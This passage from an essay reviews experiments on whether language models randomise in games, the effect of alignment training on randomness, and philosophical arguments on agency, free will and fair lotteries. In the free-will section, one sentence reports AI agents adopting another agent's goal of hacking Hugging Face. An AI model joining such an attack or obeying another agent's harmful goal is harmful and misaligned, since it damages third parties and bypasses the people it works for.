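| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

When playing as Row, the models responded to their own prize, much as Goeree and Holt's human participants did. Multiplying all the prizes by ten made little difference.

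When k was 2, every model's total was close to an even split, but the split came from differences between the 12 versions of the prompt, not from mixing. Gemma, playing Row, chose the first action listed in all 1,440 replies, and half of the prompts listed Top first. A user who secretly shuffled the options before each request could use this habit to get a fair random choice, but the randomness would come from the user.

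Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku in games where k was 4 or 8. In every reply, the model tried to work out the equilibrium, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and picked Top. Haiku's totals as Column look close to equilibrium, but its choice depended on which argument it followed. In the sampled replies where it chose Right, it said that Right has the larger probability in equilibrium. In those where it chose Left, it said that Left would give the two players more in total.

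Choosing one action without randomising can be rational in a single game, since an expected-utility maximiser would do the same. When k is 8, Top is better for Row if Column plays Left more than one time in eight, and four of the six models played Left more often than that as Column. Against Gemini or Qwen, however, Top earns only about half as much as Bottom. Gemini's play in the two roles is inconsistent. Its choice of Top as Row makes sense if Column plays Left often enough, but as Column it plays Right, which makes sense if Row goes for the large prize. If two copies of Gemini played each other, Row would nearly always win 1 when it could have won 2 by playing Bottom.

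### A random-number tool

Foster also let the models call a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, they called it almost every time. Their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what a perfect randomiser would show by chance over the same number of replies.

In the game, the models had to decide for themselves whether randomising would help. The last two columns of the table below show how much an informed opponent could win above its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all values of k. Foster estimated this by using half of a model's replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then playing that action against the other half.

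| Model | Called the tool (as Row, k = 8) | Chose Top with the tool available (k = 8) | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 55% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 58% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92% | 53% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 74% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
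| Gemma 4 | 1% | 99% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

When Haiku and Luna had the tool, the gains against them were too small to distinguish from zero. Without the tool, a Column player who knows that Row will play Top can win 2 by playing Right, a third more than the 1.5 that Column expects in equilibrium. Nemotron lost the most because, as Column, it nearly always chose the first action listed. When that action was Left, an opponent could collect the large prize.

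Gemma called the tool in 98 per cent of its decisions when k was 2 and in 7 per cent when k was higher. It seems to have used chance to break ties, as the theorem about mixtures allows, but not to hide its choice. Foster recommends that users who know the right probabilities give the model both those probabilities and the tool.

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, also separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. Two models each have seven horses of different speeds and race them one at a time, using each horse once. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before every race, the experimenter offers each model a randomly chosen horse. The stronger models mostly took the offer when the prompt described the equilibrium and their opponent was also strong. Against weaker models, they tended to ignore the offer and exploit the opponent's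 habits. The weaker models rarely took the offer under any prompt. Each pairing played only ten tournaments, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### Other ways to supply the chance

Language models are much better at using a random number they are given than at making one up. When Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters converted it into samples that passed tests for an even distribution and a bell curve. Letting a model write and run its own code can be unreliable. The test system appeared to restart the random number generator from a fixed seed for each request, so the same numbers recurred until the prompt told the model to set the seed from the clock.

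Another option is to have the model write down the probabilities and let an ordinary program draw from them. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability that was misplaced, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's error was 0.03 when it described a distribution, but at least 0.43 under all eight prompts that asked it to sample one answer at a time.

Some methods use only the model's own randomness. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) adapts rejection sampling, which proposes results and keeps only some of them, to biased coin tosses. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), the model produces two seeds and turns them into a sample in several steps of arithmetic. This method's samples were closer to the target distribution than those of competing methods in 24 of 25 tests.

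Arithmetic can help because it combines many slightly random draws. Suppose that a model writes a string of digits and that each is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. The sum of n digits is odd with probability

½ − ½(1 − 2 × 0.7)ⁿ,

which is 0.42 for two digits, 0.505 for five and 0.49995 for ten. In practice, a model's digits are not independent, so a designer who needs a guarantee should use an outside source.

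### What training does to randomness

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which West and Potts (2025) call alignment. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, they compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model chose fairly evenly, while the aligned versions strongly favoured 7, as people often do. In lists of ten numbers, the base model repeated itself about as often as a true random process would, but the aligned versions tended to avoid repeats.

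They also tested the models in rock-paper-scissors and in a game of hide-and-seek with several hiding places. The opponent could read the model's probabilities before each round and made the best reply to them. The versions with 70 billion parameters did as follows:

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors won | Rock-paper-scissors lost | Hide-and-seek won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34% | 49% | 76% |
| Tulu, trained on example answers | 26% | 48% | 53% |
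| Tulu, full training | 22% | 56% | 33% |
| Llama-Instruct | 17% | 67% | 31% |
| Perfectly even play | 33% | 33% | 86% |

The aligned versions became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. West and Potts suspect a trade-off, because the versions that scored higher on standard benchmarks tended to do worse here.

Jang and colleagues traced the change through the training of another model, OLMo-2. Its average error in sampling was 0.24 before alignment, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training does not always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, sampled about as well as its base model, with errors of 0.17 and 0.20. The version trained to follow instructions had an error of 0.54.

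This may be partly because the training scores answers one at a time, so it cannot reward a model for answering differently next time. Under the fine-tuning objective described earlier, with T = 0.1, an even split between two answers becomes 95 to 5 if one scores just 0.3 higher. But rewards cannot be the whole cause, because Jang and colleagues found a similar loss in a Mistral model that was reportedly fine-tuned only on example answers. Base models are not reliable samplers either, since all three that Jang's team compared with aligned versions failed on both of the harder distributions.

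### Repeated games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies against themselves, with a prompt stating that the equilibrium was an even mix of heads and tails. The three larger models chose each about equally often, but did so by alternating. In some runs without random draws, one player won every round even though both players had chosen heads and tails exactly equally often.

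Language models can be much better at finding patterns in an opponent's play than at avoiding them in their own. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, each of which a player could beat by spotting its pattern. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the programs with fixed rules, and they found the patterns sooner, though neither people nor models could exploit the most complex one. Random play would not have exploited any of these patterns. Wang and colleagues then looked for short programs that predicted the players' moves. The best one for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move, while the best one for Gemini also tracked which move tended to follow which. These predictive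 programs were much more accurate for both people and models than assuming random play was.

### How people compare

Foster summarises the laboratory evidence as showing that groups of people often come close to equilibrium in their totals, while individuals depart from it. In 1987 Barry O'Neill published an experiment on a card game in which the totals fitted the theory well. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-examined the data three years later and found that many players' choices depended on earlier rounds, a pattern an alert opponent could have exploited.

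Professional athletes do better. In equilibrium, a tennis player wins the same share of points when serving to either side. Mark Walker and John Wooders reported in 2001 that top players did this, although they switched sides more often than they would have by chance. In 2003 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that professional penalty takers scored at about the same rate on both sides, and that their earlier kicks did not help predict the next one.

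People and models fail in different ways. People often match probabilities, as with the two levers, whereas most models always choose the more likely option. People also avoid repeating themselves because they remember their last choice. A model starts each new conversation without that memory, so it may give the same answer in a thousand conversations. It starts to alternate only when it can see its earlier choices.

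### Copies of one model

Copies of a model share their habits, so an opponent who learns how one copy plays can predict the others, whereas learning one person's habits reveals little about the next person's. Foster measures how often two replies to the same prompt choose the same action. When k was 8 and the models played Row with reasoning, two replies agreed 90 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in equilibrium. With the tool available, agreement fell to between 50 and 52 per cent for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, but was still 98 per cent for Gemma.

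Someone who has played against one copy can therefore often predict another without having its program. The more people use the same model, the more useful it is to study how it chooses. Agreement is also a problem when copies need to act differently, like the two programs that succeed only if they print different digits. However, Foster compared replies to identical prompts, and many of the choices changed when the options were reordered. No one has tested whether an opponent could apply what they learned from one use of a model to another.

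None of Foster's six models was among the strongest available in November 2026, and the other experiments used earlier models. So far, larger models have not reliably been better at randomising. West and Potts found that the versions with 70 billion parameters picked single numbers less evenly than those with 8 billion, although the larger base model did better in both games.

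## What randomness and unpredictability imply about agency

Two objections to the idea that machines choose would, if both were sound, mean that nothing could ever choose, because every act either follows from what came before or involves some chance. One is that a language model that nearly always picks Top is easy to predict, so it only follows its program and makes no real choice. The other is that when a random-number tool makes the model's replies hard to predict, the tool is choosing.

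The complaints treat agency, free will and responsibility as one idea. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting. Free will is a kind of control over one's own choices, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. Responsibility concerns who should answer for an act. A guard dog, for example, has agency because it pursues goals, but people don't hold it legally responsible for what it does.

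### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting a system. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's make-up. One who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett thought that having beliefs and goals amounts to being a system that this method predicts well.

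Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Supposing that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, so physics predicts its path better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are equally simple descriptions. For a program that plays Go well, the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

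The intentional stance often predicts an agent's results better than its actions. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that someone playing chess against a much stronger opponent can be almost sure of losing without being able to foresee the opponent's moves. If the weaker player gives each of the opponent's moves a probability of 0.3 beforehand, a series of 40 moves has a probability of 0.3⁴⁰, or about one in 10²¹, yet the player may be 99 per cent sure of losing. The opponent's moves are not random, however. A program that drew its moves at random from the weaker player's forecasts would be just as hard for that player to predict, but it would play far worse.

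### Two formal tests

*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance an increasingly useful way to predict AI agents, but precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" are still missing. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on Dennett's idea. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by treating all its actions as equally likely. The softmax rule supplies one forecast for each temperature, from perfect play to pure chance, and the best forecast sets the score:

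score = max over T of Σ π(a) [ln π_T(a) − ln(1/n)],

where π(a) is how often the system takes action a, π_T(a) is the softmax forecast at temperature T, and n is the number of actions. T may also be negative, for a system that works against the goal.

In their example, a mouse notices whether a piece of cheese is on its left or right, then moves one way or the other. Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the softmax forecast matches its behaviour exactly at a temperature of 1.44, and the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.

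Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of description of a system. A device model is a table of what the system does in each situation. In an agent model, the system has a goal and takes the best action for it with some fixed probability. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent, given its observed behaviour.

A small version of this test works for the mouse. The agent model has one unknown number, the probability of going towards the cheese. The device model has two, the probability of turning right when the cheese is on the left and when it is on the right. If all values are equally likely at the start, the agent model gives a particular record of n trials with h successes a probability of h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!. The device model gives it the product of two such terms, one for each position of the cheese. After 100 trials, with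 the cheese on each side 50 times and the mouse's choices matching its odds exactly, the results are:

| Mouse's policy | Goal-directedness score | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 96% |
| Towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 84% |
| Fair coin | 0 | 80% |
| Always right | 0 | almost 0% |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 96% |

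A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. More surprisingly, the second test classes the coin-tossing mouse as a probable agent. Both models can describe this mouse, but the agent model needs only one number to do so, by treating the mouse as wanting the cheese but being very bad at finding it.

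Orseau and colleagues got the opposite result when they moved an object at random around a grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. After 100 moves, their test put the probability that the object was a device at 92 per cent. Yet a model that gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have described the moves better than either the device model or the agent model. The test's result for random behaviour seems to depend mostly on how each model handles noise. The result was much clearer for an object that went straight to a balloon, with odds of more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent.

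### When the best policy is random

Neither test treats randomness that serves a goal as evidence of goal-directedness. In the equilibrium of lopsided matching pennies with k = 8, Column plays Left one time in eight. But Left and Right then have the same expected payoff for Column, so the softmax forecast is 50 per cent for each at every temperature, and Column's goal-directedness score is 0.

Column does even worse on the other test. Suppose Column plays Left in 10 of 80 rounds. An agent model that breaks ties evenly gives this record a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, while a device model with one unknown probability of Left gives it about nine billion times as much. The test therefore favours treating Column as a biased coin, even though Column has played perfectly.

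Each player's equilibrium mix depends on the opponent's payoffs, so an observer who knows game theory would need Row's payoffs to predict Column's odds. An agent therefore can't be defined as anything whose behaviour an observer can predict from its own goals, because in a game the observer may need every player's goals and may still learn only the odds of each move.

The score also changes if the observer looks at the choice of policy instead of the choice of action. Suppose an engineer picks one of eleven programs to play ordinary matching pennies. The programs play heads with probability 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent, and the opponent can read the chosen program's odds. The 50 per cent program is the only best choice. An engineer who always picks it scores ln 11, or 2.40, the highest possible score.

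### What a record of behaviour leaves out

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes cases in which random and optimal behaviour look the same. For a mouse that wants cheese, all routes through a maze are equally good if the maze has no cheese, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns. Every mixed equilibrium is also like this, because all the actions in a player's mix are equally good.

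Rajcic and Søgaard also ask which goal the observer should test. The mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure depends heavily on the choice of goal. If the observer may count a system's own actions as its goal, every deterministic policy gets the top score, so the machine that alternates heads and tails would count as fully directed at alternating. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. The designers of the tests make weaker claims than objectivity would require. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, since the system may still have one.

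Another objection is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that anyone who infers agency from behaviour alone cannot tell an agent from a good imitation of one.

In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a definition of an agent that avoids part of this problem, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. Ann tosses a fair coin in matching pennies, and the photon machine also gives heads half the time, so their records may be indistinguishable. But if Ann learns that Bob has glued his coin heads up, she will stop tossing and play heads, while the photon machine will carry on as before. Her coin-tossing is part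 of her agency because she would give it up if it stopped serving her goal. An observer can learn this only by changing the situation or by knowing how she works.

### Whether a predictable machine chooses

The argument that predictable machines lack agency starts from the idea that a choice requires more than one open option. If someone can work out what a machine will do from its program and inputs, the argument goes, only that option was ever open, so the machine did not choose.

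The same reasoning can also be used against human agency. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) sets out Peter van Inwagen's version, the consequence argument: if determinism is true, the state of the universe in the time of the dinosaurs fixed what we do today. We cannot change that state, so we cannot change what we do.

Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a world of mechanical laws, understand "open" differently. The driver at the stop sign could have driven through, in the sense that they would have if a ticket had cost 5 instead of 20. Someone who knows the driver's costs can predict that the driver will stop, but only because the driver weighs those costs. Likewise, a friend who is certain to refuse a bribe still chooses to refuse it.

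Opponents reply that this shows only what the driver would have done with different reasons, not that the driver could have acted differently with the same ones. Chance would provide that possibility, but it would not give the driver more control. If the photon machine operated the brakes, nobody could predict whether the car would stop, and the driver would have less control over it than before.

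Choosing in the everyday sense does not seem to require unpredictability, whether or not free will does. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes ordinary deliberation as modelling the world, comparing the consequences of different actions, and selecting the one that best serves one's goals. A chess program can do all of this and still be predictable, since someone else can run a copy of it and get the same move.

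### Why deciders cannot always foresee their decisions

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, explains why a decision can feel open even if it is fully determined. Lloyd treats a decider as a program that takes a question and answers yes or no, or never finishes. The argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will finish:

1. Number all the deciders and all the questions. Suppose that a forecasting program can always work out what any decider will answer to any question, or that it will never answer.
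2. Use this program to build a contrary decider. Given question k, it looks up the forecast for decider k on question k. If the forecast is yes, it answers no. Otherwise it answers yes.
3. The contrary decider has a number of its own. When it gets the question with that number, it does the opposite of what the program forecasts for it. No program can therefore forecast every decision.

Real deciders have limited time, so Lloyd also considers deciders whose failure to answer within T steps counts as a no. A forecasting program can then exist, but it must sometimes take more than T steps. If it never did, a decider that does the opposite of its own forecast could also finish in time, and the forecast would be wrong. Lloyd concludes that a decider has no general way to predict its decisions faster than it makes them.

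The theorem rules out a method that predicts every decision, but many decisions are easy to predict. Lloyd used to study the menu at a favourite restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, but he always ordered the same dish, and his wife knew in advance what it would be.

Aaronson objects that Lloyd's argument does not rule out one person predicting another. If Alice has slightly more computing power than Bob and enough information about him, she can predict what he will do, keep the prediction to herself, and show him afterwards that she was right. The argument therefore explains the feeling of freedom better than it shows that freedom exists, and Lloyd allows for both readings.

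Lloyd proposes a self-administered test for whether something is likely to believe that it has free will. The subject asks whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can model its own behaviour and that of others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. A subject that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last probably believes that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system passes.

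The answers alone prove little, because a simple machine could be programmed to give "yes, yes, yes, no", and a language model could have learned them from human writing. A model that samples its words also has a more ordinary reason for being unable to predict them, because it has no access to the random numbers used in sampling.

*Free agency and determinism* (2021) examines a related idea, computational sourcehood. Roughly, a process is the source of its own actions if nobody can predict them without reproducing the relevant parts of the process. On this view, someone who predicts a decision by running a copy of the decider has not bypassed the deliberation, because it still takes place inside the copy.

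### Uncertainty without probabilities

Aaronson looks for a stronger limit that applies to other people's predictions. He calls a system free if no outside observer could, without destroying it, learn enough to give accurate probabilities for what it will do. He distinguishes this freedom from free will, part of which he thinks lies beyond science, but he suspects free will requires it.

Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. Almost everyone would agree on the probability that the last digit of the Dow Jones average three weeks from now will be even, but no such agreement is possible on whether humans will meet an alien civilisation within 500 years. An observer of a free system would, like the urn bettor, have only a range of probabilities.

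By this standard, ordinary randomness does not make anything free. Physicists can give exact odds for when a radioactive nucleus will decay, and nobody thinks the nucleus has free will. Aaronson imagines a robot that takes its random numbers from such decays. If an engineer replaced the decays with a pseudorandom simulation, it would be odd to say the robot had lost its free will.

Quantum physics might still provide the right kind of uncertainty. The no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. If brains amplify tiny quantum details that go back to the early universe, an observer could not measure those details without disturbing them, and known physics might give no probabilities for them. Aaronson calls this an open scientific question and is sceptical of his own proposal.

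The experiments so far show only that people are partly predictable. In one, researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead and with about 60 per cent accuracy. A crude program that Aaronson wrote did better without scans. People typed G or H in any order, and the program correctly predicted the next letter about 70 per cent of the time from the letters they had already typed.

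An ordinary computer program is not free in Aaronson's sense, because anyone who has it can copy it. He sees no testable difference between a perfect predictor of a mind and a second copy of that mind. He would therefore take only one box in Newcomb's problem, because for all he knows he is the copy the predictor is running, in which case his choice helps cause the million to be there. He also thinks that deleting one of several copies of a simulated person would be at worst like damaging property, while deleting the last copy would be like murder, because it would destroy something irreplaceable.

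Aaronson raises a serious objection to his own view. Suppose that an AI program as intelligent as a person breaks ties using the movements of a gerbil in a box, and that nobody can give accurate probabilities for those movements. The program would be free in his sense, but only until someone unplugged the box. He replies that the gerbil is easy to separate from the program, whereas a brain's noise may not be separable from its thinking.

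This reply may protect brains, but it doesn't explain why the gerbil should matter to the program. Similarly, on ordinary servers, a model's answer at temperature 0 can depend on how many other people are using it, but nobody would say that this makes the model freer.

Aaronson accepts that free will is compatible with mechanical laws, but not with a working machine that predicts everything a person does. A stricter compatibilist would say free will is compatible with both. How well others can predict a machine certainly affects whether they can trust or exploit it, as when Alice was deciding whether to lend money to Bob's robot. It is much less clear that predictability affects whether the machine weighs its options.

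### Free will in language-model agents

In 2025, Frank Martela argued that some agents built on language models have "functional free will". Drawing on Dennett and the philosopher Christian List, he requires a system to have goals, to face real alternatives, and to control its actions through its intentions. His two examples are an imaginary assassin drone and Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft by setting itself tasks, writing code to carry them out, and correcting the code when it fails. Martela thinks nobody can make sense of what these systems do without supposing that they meet all three conditions. He does not claim that they are conscious.

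One objection is that a machine agent's goals belong to the people who run the software. *Math for AI safety* calls this an old reflex, and cites an incident in July 2026 in which one AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, and they adopted it. The goal still came from outside those agents, but people get many of their goals from others too.

An observer also probably does not need to mention goals. With Voyager's code, the model's parameters and enough computing power, someone could predict every move by calculation alone. Dennett replied to arguments like this that such an observer would miss a real pattern. They could predict that Voyager will dig in a certain spot, but would not see that it would have dug somewhere else if the iron had been there.

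Martela's case is strongest as an argument about agency. Many philosophers think the free will that matters for responsibility also requires the ability to understand and act on moral reasons. The drone might meet all of Martela's conditions without this ability, and the people who sent it would still be responsible for the deaths. None of Martela's conditions involves chance, so Voyager would have the same claim to functional free will if its model always chose the most likely token.

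### Whether randomising gives up authorship

Icard raises the worry that an agent that randomises gives up some authorship of the act, and perhaps some responsibility for it, because randomising cuts the link between the act and any reason for it. Lloyd likewise says that when someone tosses a coin, the coin makes the decision. Zollman recalls a comic strip in which Donald Duck settles difficult decisions by tossing a coin and ends up driving the wrong way down a road. He is fined $50 for "letting a dime do your thinking for you", not for his driving.

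Philosophers raise a similar worry, the luck objection, against the view that free choices must be undetermined. Van Inwagen imagines someone who hesitates between lying and telling the truth, and then tells the truth. Suppose God rewinds the world a thousand times to the moment before the choice. If the choice is undetermined, the person will lie in some of the replays, although nothing about the person was different beforehand. Their telling the truth the first time then looks like luck.

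Anyone can replay a language model's decision by sending the same request again. When Gemini 3.1 Pro guarded four servers, it usually inspected server C and sometimes server B. If an attacker gets into server B while the model is inspecting C, nothing in the model or its instructions explains why it didn't inspect B that time.

The objection depends on the assumption that an agent is the author of an act only if it had a reason to do that act rather than the alternative. This condition seems too strict. A shopper who takes one of several identical tins of soup has no reason to prefer that tin, but still chose to buy soup. Similarly, an agent that randomises can have reasons for tossing a coin and for the odds it uses. It is the author of the policy, which it carries out by tossing the coin.

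The designer of a policy is responsible for whatever the policy may lead to. A robot that follows the softmax rule will occasionally take an action much worse than the best one available. If that action injures someone, the designer cannot blame the random number generator, because they chose a rule that was bound to select it eventually. The designer is responsible for accepting that risk, even though nobody chose when the accident would happen.

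### A lottery for a scarce medicine

A hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients who will die without it but are equally likely to recover with it. Most people would find it fairer to toss a coin than to treat the patient whose name comes first in the alphabet, but an expected-utility maximiser may just as well do either.

The philosopher John Broome argues that both patients have a claim to the medicine. The hospital cannot satisfy both claims, but it can partly satisfy each by giving the patients an equal chance. Peter Stone, a political theorist, values lotteries because they separate the act from reasons, which keeps out bad reasons such as bribes and prejudice. Icard notes that a lottery can also make a decision less agonising, though people are often reluctant to leave grave moral decisions to chance even when they think the options are equally good.

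The hospital is still responsible for the decision to hold a lottery. Suppose it has one dose of a medicine and two patients, one with a 90 per cent chance of recovery if treated and the other with 30 per cent. Tossing a fair coin saves 0.6 lives on average, compared with 0.9 if the first patient gets the dose. The hospital must be able to defend giving up an expected 0.3 lives for fairness. It does not have to explain why one patient won the toss rather than the other, because a fair lottery does not select the winner for a reason.

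A pseudorandom draw would work just as well, as long as nobody who can influence the list of patients knows the seed. Asking a language model to pick a patient would be much riskier. Some models nearly always choose the first option listed, and if many hospitals used the same model, the same patients might lose out at all of them.

### A goalkeeper's mixed strategy

A goalkeeper randomises for a different reason, which is to keep the kicker guessing. Suppose that the kicker is better at shooting right, and that the chances of a goal are:

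| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the left | 60% | 90% |
| Kick to the right | 90% | 70% |

If the goalkeeper always dives the same way and the kicker knows it, the chance of a goal is 90 per cent. The goalkeeper can lower it to 78 per cent, wherever the kicker aims, by diving to the kicker's right 60 per cent of the time and to the kicker's left otherwise.

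Suppose the goalkeeper's chance device picks left and the ball goes right. A coach can reasonably ask why the goalkeeper dives left four times in ten, and the goalkeeper can answer with the figures in the table. There is no similar answer to why the goalkeeper dived left on this kick. The coach can judge the policy over many penalties, but one goal is weak evidence that the policy was wrong.

Goalkeepers are not always judged on their overall mix of diving left, diving right and staying in the centre. In 2007, Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues examined 286 penalty kicks and found that goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only about 6 per cent of them, although nearly 29 per cent of the shots went there. The researchers suggested that letting in a goal feels worse after standing still than after diving, because people expect a dive. A goalkeeper whose critics judge each dive separately has a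 reason to depart from the best mix. A machine whose owners judged each choice separately would have the same reason, because any good mix will sometimes pick the wrong side.
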